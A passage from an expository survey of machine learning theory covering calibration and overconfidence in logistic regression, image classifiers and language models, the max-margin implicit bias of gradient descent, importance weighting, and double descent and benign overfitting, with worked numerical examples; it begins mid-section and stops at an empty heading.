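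Softmax regression was also trained on five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images and 3,072 pixel values as features. It was overconfident on the real labels, which don't come from a logistic model, and more overconfident on artificial labels generated by one. This is evidence that overconfidence also occurs when the theory's assumptions don't hold, but the classifier was still linear.

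### Stopping early

Overconfidence is most extreme when the data are separable, because the weights grow without limit as training continues and every prediction tends to 0% or 100%. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of stopping earlier. It assumes Gaussian inputs, noisy labels from a logistic model, and at least as many features as examples.

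They measure calibration error more strictly than Bai and colleagues, as the average squared difference between each input's predicted and true probabilities. If gradient descent runs forever, this error stays above a positive constant however many examples there are, and the test loss goes to infinity. With a well-chosen stopping time, both the calibration error and the excess test loss tend to zero as the number of examples grows.

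The proof bounds how far gradient descent can move. For any reference weight vector u, suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of u. With a small enough step size, the weights one step earlier are no further from u than u is from zero, so they are at most twice as long as u. If u is close to the true weights, early stopping yields a low loss without enormous weights. Ridge regularization has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues show that after t steps of size η, the weights are within 45 degrees of the ridge solution with λ = 1/(ηt) and between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long.

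In an illustration with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, test loss and test error were both low partway through training and rose once the model began to fit every label.

The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the guarantee is about the best possible stopping time. The theorem also assumes that the total variance of the features stays finite as n grows, which means that most features must have very small variance. If all p features have variance 1 and κ stays fixed, the bound on the excess loss doesn't shrink to zero. Early stopping can still keep the model's confidence from growing without limit in that case, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the predicted probabilities become correct.

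### Image classifiers

Older image classifiers were overconfident, much like unpenalized logistic regression. Bai and colleagues cite a 2017 measurement by Guo and colleagues, in which a network on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. Making networks deeper and wider also made them more overconfident, as we would expect if the cause were too few examples per parameter.

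Newer networks are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six types of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The three newer types, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.4 percentage points. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 3.8 points.

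Maximum-likelihood logistic regression errs towards overconfidence, so it can't explain the underconfidence of the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues studied. A penalized version can, because a very strong ridge penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero, and the model then predicts probabilities near 50% even for inputs it could classify reliably. Something similar may be happening in the newer networks, which had extensive pretraining and modern regularization, but the study compared finished models and didn't vary these factors one at a time. The number of parameters isn't enough to explain calibration either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports evidence that a network's structure matters more for calibration than its size.

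Much of the error in neural networks also seems to be one of scale. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data. In the logistic example with κ = 0.2, dividing by about 2.6 would remove nearly all of the overconfidence. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's gap from 9.4 points to 1.6 and the Vision Transformer's from 3.8 to 2.1. But the right number depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images severely, the rescaled EVA model was worse calibrated than the original, by 3.4 points at the highest level of corruption.

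The older networks are therefore plausibly overconfident for the same reason as logistic regression. Both have few examples per parameter and a loss that keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the model fits the training labels. These measurements don't establish a shared cause, because none of them isolates what causes the overconfidence within a network.

### Language models

Pretrained language models have billions of weights, yet they are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each question several times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated on all four question sets.

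One explanation for calibration in pretrained models is that pretraining minimizes cross-entropy and so should find easy improvements. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, and training would probably have made that change. Calibration is provably equivalent to the absence of such improvements, but the claim that pretraining finds them all is still partly a conjecture.

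At the maximum-likelihood weights of a logistic regression, scaling all the weights slightly up or down doesn't change the training loss to first order, so on the training data the model is, on average, neither overconfident nor underconfident. On new data, shrinking the weights would reduce the loss, because the model partly fit noise. The overconfidence thus comes from the gap between training and test loss. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text only once or a few times, which keeps that gap small, so logistic regression would lead us to expect good calibration from language models despite their many weights. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a related calculation to measure miscalibration in language models: it rescales the probabilities of the likelier answers and takes the resulting slope of the loss.

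Later training often damages this calibration. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, models fine-tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, whatever the style of answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on human feedback, Llama 2's answers depended more on how the question was phrased. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuning hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy, and fine-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning and synthetic training data are the main causes.

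A shortage of examples can't fully explain overconfidence when training rewards only correct answers, because that objective favours complete certainty even with unlimited data. Suppose answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which case it is in. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But choosing A with probability 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always choosing A gives 0.6. Logistic regression with its usual loss has no counterpart to this effect.

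Logistic regression also has no counterpart to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this made calibration unreliable even in pretrained models. They think this is because a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

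Early stopping might limit the damage from fine-tuning, but it wouldn't change which policy earns the most reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the reward itself in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their models state a confidence with each answer and lose points in proportion to the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, the best policy is to answer A and state 60%. Across a range of datasets, this reward improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

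## Which separating classifier gradient descent picks

On separable data, many directions of the weight vector classify every training example correctly, and gradient descent converges to one of them as the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this is the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

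### The max-margin theorem

The distance from an example to the boundary is y w·x/|w|, which is negative if the example is on the wrong side. Rescaling w doesn't move the boundary, so we can scale any separating w until the nearest example has y w·x = 1. Its distance is then 1/|w|, and the largest margin belongs to the shortest vector:

w_SVM = the shortest w with y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example

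The initials stand for support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that solves this problem directly. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps of gradient descent on separable data,

w(t) = w_SVM ln t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term keeps growing, so it eventually determines the direction. The starting point doesn't matter, and neither does the step size if it is small enough. (The loss also converges at any larger constant step size, as Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, recount.) The loss contains no penalty on the length of the weights, yet the limit is the same direction that ridge regularization gives as its strength λ shrinks to zero.

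Gradient descent picks the maximum-margin classifier because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. For a large score, the loss is close to exp(−y w·x), and so is the factor that multiplies the example in the gradient. Suppose |w| = 10 and two examples are at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their factors are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, so the nearer example counts about 22,000 times as much. At |w| = 20 it counts about 485 million times as much. In the end only the nearest examples, the support vectors, move the weights, and w becomes a positive combination of them, each multiplied by its label. Such a combination satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the shortest-vector problem, and because that problem is convex, satisfying them is enough to make it a solution. The exponential tail also explains why the weights grow logarithmically. If the nearest example's score is ln t after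 t steps, its factor is 1/t, and adding up 1/t over all steps gives about ln t again.

Which classifier training picks depends on the optimizer. According to the overview in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), stochastic gradient descent and momentum lead to the same classifier. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead maximizes a margin that uses the largest single weight in place of the length |w|. If the bias term enters as the weight on a constant feature, it counts towards |w|, whereas a standard support vector machine leaves it out. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, use the version with a bias to explain delayed generalization.

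### An example with two data points

The label and the input enter the loss only through their product, so take two training examples with yx = (1, 0) and yx = (0, 2). The total loss is

ln(1 + exp(−w₁)) + ln(1 + exp(−2w₂))

At w = 0, both examples have a factor of one half, so the first step points along (1, 2). The max-margin problem requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, and its solution is (1, 1/2). Gradient descent therefore starts with a larger weight on the second feature and must end with a larger weight on the first.

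Let the steps be tiny, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. The two weights then follow separate equations:

dw₁/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w₁))  and  dw₂/dt = 2/(1 + exp(2w₂))

Starting from zero, the solutions satisfy

w₁ + exp(w₁) = t + 1  and  2w₂ + exp(2w₂) = 4t + 1

For large t the exponentials dominate, so w₁ is about ln t and w₂ is about ½ ln(4t) = ½ ln t + 0.69. This is an instance of the theorem, with w_SVM = (1, 1/2) and a remainder of (0, 0.69). The second weight grows half as fast because the second input is twice as long, so half the weight gives the same score.

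Now multiply the second example's loss by ten. The 4t in its equation becomes 40t, so w₂ reaches every value about ten times sooner. For large t it is about ½ ln t + 1.84. The tenfold weight has added a constant, ½ ln 10 = 1.15, and has not changed the growth rate. The ratio w₂/w₁, which fixes the boundary, develops as follows:

| Training time t | w₂/w₁ with equal weights | w₂/w₁ with the second example weighted tenfold |
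|---|---|---|
| first step | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both columns approach the same limit, but extremely slowly. The ratio falls to 0.51 at about t = 10³⁰ with equal weights and at about t = 10⁸⁰ with the tenfold weight, but the training loss is already close to one millionth at t = 1,000,000. In general, the loss falls like 1/t and the error in the direction falls like 1/ln t.

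A classifier can therefore keep changing long after its training loss appears to have converged. Its test loss may rise meanwhile, because longer weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate on held-out data instead, which suits people who need only labels, not probabilities. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that improvement came by epoch 400, when the held-out error was already 9.1% and the network still misclassified 0.07% of its training images. The run didn't measure whether the network was approaching a max-margin solution, so on its own it shows only a resemblance to logistic regression.

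### Importance weights as a test

The tenfold weight in the example is an importance weight. Practitioners use such weights when the training data have a different mix from the population they care about. Suppose 10% of the patients in a training set have a disease, but half of the patients at the clinic where the model will be used do. Weighting each sick patient by 5 and each healthy one by 5/9 corrects for the difference. A model too simple to fit all its training data has to make some mistakes, and the weights influence which ones. A model that separates the data doesn't face this trade-off. If gradient descent selects among separating solutions for deep networks as it does for logistic regression, importance weights should lose their effect over long training.

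Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this prediction. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks. The result was the same when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that the true classes overlapped but the network could still fit every example.

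Deleting examples from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo the change. Logistic regression behaves the same way, because deleting an example can remove a support vector, and reweighting the remaining examples doesn't move them.

Byrd and Lipton also compared two kinds of regularization. A ridge penalty stops the weights from growing without limit, so the nearest examples never fully determine the classifier, and importance weights should keep some influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't penalize long weight vectors and so shouldn't have this effect. Both predictions held, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism because the experiment changed the supposed cause inside a network. The results for batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each mini-batch, fit less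 well. A residual network that used it still responded to importance weights after 1,000 epochs, and the response disappeared without it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why, since the weights in the final layer still grew large.

Ridge regularization is an awkward remedy because the effect of the importance weights then depends on λ. In the two-example model with λ = 0.01, the tenfold weight raises the final ratio w₂/w₁ from 0.67 to 0.96. With λ = 0.0001, the ratio rises only from 0.59 to 0.73. With early stopping, the effect depends on the stopping time, as the table shows. The clinic's patient data don't determine the right λ or stopping time.

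Later work mostly accepts the finding and looks for ways around it. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that on separable data the weights affect the speed of convergence, as in the example, where w₂ follows the same path ten times faster. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) changes the loss so that its tail falls as a power of the score instead of exponentially, which lets distant examples keep a share of the gradient. If the loss in the two-example model falls like 1/score, w₂/w₁ settles at 0.79 with equal weights and at 1.71 with the tenfold weight. On imbalanced CIFAR-10 data and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, importance weighting with such a loss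 did significantly better than cross-entropy.

### Margins in deep networks

A deep network's score is not linear in its weights, but it often scales with them in a simple way. Consider a network with L layers, no bias terms and ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its score by c^L. Networks with this property are homogeneous. If w now stands for all the weights in the network, its normalized margin is

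the smallest y × score in the training set, divided by |w|^L

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyzed a smoothed version of this margin, which replaces the smallest score with a function of the loss. They proved that once the training loss is small enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. Any direction the weights settle into satisfies the KKT conditions for the problem of finding the shortest w with y × score ≥ 1 for every training example. The exponential tail of the loss has the same role as in logistic regression. For ReLU networks, however, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.

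In experiments on MNIST, the normalized margin of a convolutional network kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. With a step size that grew as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also kept rising in networks with bias terms, which aren't homogeneous.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to networks that are only approximately homogeneous when their weights are large. These include networks with bias terms, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or smooth activation functions such as GELU. The result applies only after the training loss has become small compared with the network's departure from homogeneity. The paper's definition excludes normalization layers and softmax attention, so it does not cover the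 standard transformers behind most language models.

At least one result covers attention. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a minimal attention model that learns to find a matching item and copy it. Under explicit assumptions, its attention weights grow like ln t and align with a max-margin separator, even though the training loss is squared error. The exponential tail presumably comes from the attention layer's softmax. For other optimizers, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derive similar theorems with other measures of length.

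### Where networks miss the best margin

A solution that satisfies the KKT conditions is optimal if the problem is convex, but for a network it may not be, just as a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps can converge to a direction that doesn't maximize the margin even locally. For some datasets, this happens to two-layer ReLU networks with positive probability over the random starting weights.

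Suppose a network with two ReLU units is trained on the inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1, and the second unit starts with a negative weighted sum on both inputs. The second unit outputs zero, so its gradient is zero and its weights never move. The first unit has to fit both inputs, so it ends up pointing along (0, 1), and the normalized margin converges to 0.125. If each unit had fit one input, the margin would have been 0.26. Vardi and colleagues' counterexample also has a unit whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the network grows.

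The analogy with logistic regression holds in some settings. Fully connected networks without nonlinearities reach the largest possible margin at every depth. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum of the margin if every unit's weighted sum is nonzero on every training example at the limit of training.

Depth can also change which classifier has the best margin, because "shortest" refers to the network's weights, not those of the classifier it computes. In a diagonal linear network, the simplest example, each feature i passes through its own chain of L weights, whose product is the feature's effective weight wᵢ. The network can compute the same functions as logistic regression. With two layers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and the smallest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for a given wᵢ is 2|wᵢ|. The shortest network therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute effective weights instead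 of the sum of their squares, which favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. With more layers, it minimizes the sum of |wᵢ|^(2/L), which favours sparse solutions more strongly.

Suppose there is a single training example, with yx = (1, 2). Logistic regression started at zero only ever moves along (1, 2), so w₂/w₁ is always 2. The sparse solution uses only the second feature. To see which one a two-layer diagonal network picks, start every uᵢ at α and every vᵢ at 0, so that the effective weights are zero. Solving the equations for tiny steps gives

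wᵢ = (α²/2) sinh(2R yxᵢ)

where R increases throughout training. The function sinh is almost linear for small values and exponential for large ones. If α is large, a small R is enough to produce a good score, and the network follows logistic regression. If α is small, R must become large first, and by then the second weight has far outgrown the first. When the score reaches 5, w₂/w₁ is 2.0 for α = 10, 3.3 for α = 1 and 316 for α = 0.01.

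*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) uses diagonal networks to show how the starting scale, depth and loss move a model between fixed features and feature learning. With the logistic loss, the starting scale doesn't matter in the limit, because R goes to infinity and the first feature's share vanishes for every starting scale α. But for α = 10, w₂/w₁ reaches 316 only at a score of about 5 million, when the training loss is e^(−5,000,000), so at any realistic stopping time the starting scale matters more than the limiting result.

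### Whether training lasts long enough

Small networks can be just as slow. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analyzed a network with two ReLU units trained on two examples, at −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a million to a trillion. They think larger networks are very unlikely to be faster, though they haven't proved this. In linear models, increasing the step size as the loss falls makes convergence much faster. They warn that the larger steps can overshoot in networks, but the method worked in Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment.

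Researchers can measure whether a particular network gets close to the limit. *Position* (2026) suggests continuing to train after the training error reaches zero and tracking both the normalized margin in the last layer's input features and the angle between that layer's weights and the max-margin solution for those features.

Language-model pretraining usually doesn't satisfy the theorem's first condition, that the model predicts every training label correctly. The same few words can open many documents and continue differently in each, so no model can always predict the next word. Fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset can satisfy the condition, but usually lasts only a few epochs. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, which practitioners usually do for three or four epochs. With the more extreme importance weights, the share of sentence pairs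 that the model labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilize. Importance weights should therefore affect a model fine-tuned for three epochs, but may not affect a small image classifier trained for hundreds of epochs without a ridge penalty.

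## Double descent and harmless overfitting

On separable data, gradient descent ends at a classifier that fits every training label, including any wrong ones. Such a classifier often predicts well, although classical statistics would lead us to expect poor predictions. People tend to confuse two findings about this. In *double descent*, the test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. *Benign overfitting* is a property of a single large model, which fits wrong training labels and still predicts almost as well as any classifier could.

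A curve can have a peak and a second descent even if the largest models still predict badly. In their lecture notes, Gerbelot and colleagues estimate that researchers understand about 95% of double descent, and count the harmless fitting of noise as the remaining 5%. The name "benign overfitting" is disputed. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) objects that overfitting originally meant doing much worse on new data than on training data, which is harmful by definition, and prefers "benign interpolation".

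### Where the peak comes from

Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, study a classifier trained on only some of the relevant features. It uses the first p of d features, and p grows while the number of examples n stays fixed. Each new feature adds some signal but also another weight to estimate. Gradient descent converges to the maximum-likelihood weights below the separation threshold and to the max-margin classifier above it.

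Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, repeat the analysis for the square loss, (1 − y w·x)², which gives formulas short enough to write down. In one of their data models, inputs with label +1 form a Gaussian cloud around a mean vector μ, and inputs with label −1 form one around −μ. Each feature has variance 1 within a cloud. Suppose that d = 5n, that |μ| = 5 and that all features contribute equally. The p features in use then have a squared signal s² = 5κ, and the test error simplifies to

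Φ(−2.04 √(κ(1 − κ))) for κ < 1

Φ(−2.04 √(κ − 1)) for κ > 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The error falls until κ = 1/2, climbs to 50% at κ = 1, where the classifier is no better than guessing, and then falls again. The equations for the logistic loss have no such simple solution, but one can solve them numerically. For these data the separation threshold is at κ = 0.24.

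| κ | Square loss | Logistic loss | Either loss with a very strong ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.24 | 19% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With the square loss, the fitted weights are the sum of a useful part, which is a multiple of the true mean vector, and noise in a random direction. At κ = 0.5 the useful part has length 0.45 and the noise has length 0.53. At κ = 0.99 the useful part still has length 0.37, but the noise has grown to 4.1. At κ = 2 the lengths are 0.26 and 0.31. The peak is therefore almost entirely due to variance, meaning that another training sample of the same size would have produced very different weights.

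The variance is so large at κ = 1 because the n equations w·x = y then have exactly one solution, and the model must use it even if the weight vector is very long. Some combinations of features hardly vary across the training inputs, so using one of them to fit what the other features leave unexplained requires a very large weight. When there are more features than examples, the equations have many solutions. Gradient descent started at zero finds the shortest one, which spreads the weight over many features, and the variance falls again.

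The logistic loss has a lower and earlier peak because separating the data only requires every score to have the right sign. For each unit of useful weight, the fitted vector contains 0.84 units of noise at κ = 0.2, 1.18 at the threshold and 0.98 at κ = 0.5. At the threshold, only a very narrow range of directions separates the training data, and where that range lies depends on chance variation in the sample. Adding features widens the range, so the max-margin rule can select a better direction. In Kini and Thrampoulidis's calculations, too, the logistic loss is less sensitive to the number of features, and it beats the square loss whenever p exceeds n.

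The second descent is only partly due to less noise. According to Gerbelot and colleagues, the number of features measures a model's complexity only up to the threshold. Beyond it, the training algorithm controls complexity by selecting the shortest solution, and the number of features determines how closely the model approximates an infinitely large one. In the example above, larger models also capture more of the signal. If the additional features carried no signal, the error would eventually rise again.

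Since the peak depends on p/n, adding training examples can move a model onto it. Suppose a classifier with the square loss uses 1,000 of 5,000 features, again with |μ| = 5. Its test error is 9% with 500 examples, 50% with 1,000 and 7% with 2,000. Kini and Thrampoulidis find the same effect when the labels come from a logistic model. For a classifier that uses about half the features, the smallest of their three training sets gives the lowest error and the largest gives the highest.

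Regularization removes the peak. A very strong ridge penalty keeps the scores close to zero, where both losses are nearly straight lines, so the fitted weights point along the average of yx over the training set. That average equals the true mean vector plus noise of length √κ. The resulting classifier has test error Φ(−s²/√(s² + κ)), which here is Φ(−2.04 √κ) and falls steadily as κ grows. Such a strong penalty works well in this example because the features are independent and have equal variances. With other data, one would choose the penalty's strength using held-out examples.

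### How a classifier absorbs wrong labels

The ridge-penalized classifier avoids the peak by not fitting every label. But a classifier can fit them all and still predict well. Suppose we have n = 100 examples with p = 100,000 features from the same two clouds, now with |μ| = 10, and ten of the labels are wrong. Our weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The 90 correct examples contribute μ each and the ten wrong ones −μ each, which leaves 80μ. The rest of the sum is 100 noise vectors, one per example.

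These noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of one with itself is about 100,000, while its dot product with another is typically about 316, the square root of p. Each example's own noise vector therefore contributes about 100,000 to its score. The useful component 80μ adds 8,000 to the score of a correctly labelled example and subtracts 8,000 from that of a wrongly labelled one. The scores in favour of the training labels are then about 108,000 and 92,000, give or take 3,000, so the classifier fits all 100 labels. A max-margin classifier with every example as a support vector would give equal scores, and these are nearly equal, so the sum is close to the max-margin solution.

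The sum includes no direction specific to a new input. The 100 noise vectors together typically move its score up or down by about 3,200, while the useful component moves it 8,000 towards the correct label. The classifier therefore mislabels only 0.7% of new inputs, although it has memorized ten wrong labels.

*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) compares the irrelevant features to slack variables, which some support vector machines use to let individual examples violate the margin constraints. In the paper's simulation, 100 features each agreed with the true label 70% of the time, and the rest were coin flips. Max-margin classifiers were trained on 100 examples, each with a 5% chance of having its label flipped. The training error was always zero. As the total number of features increased from 100 to 3,000,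 the test error first fell, even though the added features contained no information about the label, and later rose.

Their theorem bounds the test error of the max-margin classifier by

η + exp(−c |μ|⁴/p)

where η is the share of wrong labels and c is a positive constant. An adversary may even choose which labels to corrupt. If the test labels are wrong equally often and at random, no classifier can do better than η, so overfitting is benign when |μ|⁴ is much larger than p. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ under the following conditions, where C is a large constant:

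- η is at most 1/C
- n is at least C ln(1/δ)
- |μ|² is at least C ln(n/δ)
- p is at least C|μ|²n and at least C n² ln(n/δ)

The last condition, which makes the noise vectors nearly perpendicular, is strict. With 10,000 examples, n² alone is 100 million. The condition also excludes the high-dimensional regime of the earlier sections, where p grows only in proportion to n.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that benign overfitting is more widespread than this. Chatterji and Long's features have to have thin tails, like Gaussian ones, and their inputs all have roughly the same length. Hashimoto and colleagues allow heavier tails, very unequal lengths and much stronger signals, provided that the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. For independent Gaussian noise with p much larger than n², the excess test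 error tends to zero exactly when the following sum does:

ηn/p + 1/|μ|² + p/(n|μ|⁴)

The term ηn/p comes from the wrong labels, and a stronger signal doesn't reduce it. Multiplying each input by its label puts the correctly labeled examples around μ and the mislabeled ones around −μ. A classifier that fits every label has to give both groups positive scores. The further apart the groups are, the more its weight vector has to turn away from μ, the direction needed to classify new inputs.

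### When fitting everything does harm

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a converse for p much larger than n². Overfitting is benign when |μ| is much larger than (p/n)^(1/4), but not when |μ| is of that order or smaller. In the case with 100 examples and 100,000 features, (p/n)^(1/4) is 5.6. If we reduce |μ| from 10 to 3, the useful component moves a new score by 720, while the noise is about 3,200. The classifier is then wrong on 41% of new inputs, compared with 0.1% for someone who knew μ.

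The main problem here is that a hundred examples are too few to locate a weak signal among 100,000 features. The error would still be 39% if the ten wrong labels were correct. Chatterji and Long cite a 2009 result by Jin that no method can learn, in a certain sense, in a related setting once the total number of features exceeds the square of the number of relevant ones. Fitting everything is more clearly harmful with the square loss at κ = 1, where the fitted classifier does no better than chance. With a strong ridge penalty, the same data and features give an error of 2%.

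### The peak in neural networks

Belkin and colleagues named double descent and demonstrated it in decision trees, random features and two-layer networks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues then found it in residual networks, other convolutional networks and transformers (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019). They also found that more data can make a network worse near the peak. Kini and Thrampoulidis present this as one of the observations their linear model reproduces.

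Tuned regularization suppresses the peak in networks, as it does in the linear model. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that the peak is no longer expected with appropriate regularization, which can include early stopping and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. They suggest this is a reason the peak is generally missing from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. In both settings, the peak appears around the size at which the model can just fit its data, more data can shift it, and regularization suppresses it, which is reasonably good evidence for a shared mechanism.

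The absence of a double descent peak in language models is weak evidence that regularization removes the peak. A model trained on far more text than it could memorize is well below the interpolation threshold. Within that range, test loss would fall as the model grew, with or without regularization.

### Tempered overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that overfitting is *tempered* in most networks that fit all their training labels. This means that as the number of training examples n goes to infinity, the test error settles at a value worse than the best possible but better than guessing. Overfitting is benign if the error instead approaches the best possible, and catastrophic if the classifier ends up guessing. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If 10%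 of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of the copied labels will be wrong too, however many examples there are.

Researchers trained a large residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. The test error increased with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. The network's overfitting was therefore tempered rather than benign, since the damage from benign overfitting would have disappeared with more data.

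This doesn't contradict the theorems on benign overfitting, which let the number of features grow faster than n², whereas the number of pixels in a photograph stays the same as one collects more of them. Logistic regression at a fixed κ is also typically tempered. In the table above, the max-margin classifier at κ = 2 has an error of 0.5%, compared with 0.08% for a classifier that uses the true mean vector, and more examples at the same ratio wouldn't close the gap. Mallinar and colleagues also point to results in which the excess error of certain fitting methods shrinks as the dimension of the data grows, so tempered overfitting can be mild.

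Gerbelot and colleagues also place overfitting in most practical cases between benign and harmful, but much closer to benign. A little regularization usually helps slightly, and the exact amount rarely matters much. In the example above, we can identify the directions that absorbed the ten wrong labels. The network experiment measured only how much damage wrong labels did, so we don't yet know whether networks absorb them in the same way.

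### Peaks during training

Test loss can also fall, rise and fall again over a single training run. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines this in image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures. In the larger models, test loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose, and then fell again. Training time and model size were partly interchangeable. The peak in test loss across model sizes appeared only after enough updates and moved to smaller models as training went on.

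The large image classifiers studied by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues kept improving after the second descent began. Sufficiently large diffusion models, however, eventually got worse again and moved towards memorizing their training images. This is plausible because a diffusion model solves its training problem perfectly by reproducing those images, while a classifier that fits every training label must still give an answer on other inputs, and that answer can be good. The analogy with max-margin classification therefore fails for these diffusion models if they are trained long enough.

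Whether a peak appears during training also depends on the data. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained large networks to sort simulated collider events into four classes. A peak appeared with 7 million events in their natural, unequal proportions, but not with 800,000 events in equal proportions. Its proposed explanation is that unequal classes change how fast the network learns different features. That may be right, but the two datasets also differed almost ninefold in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class balance.

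### Seeing each example once

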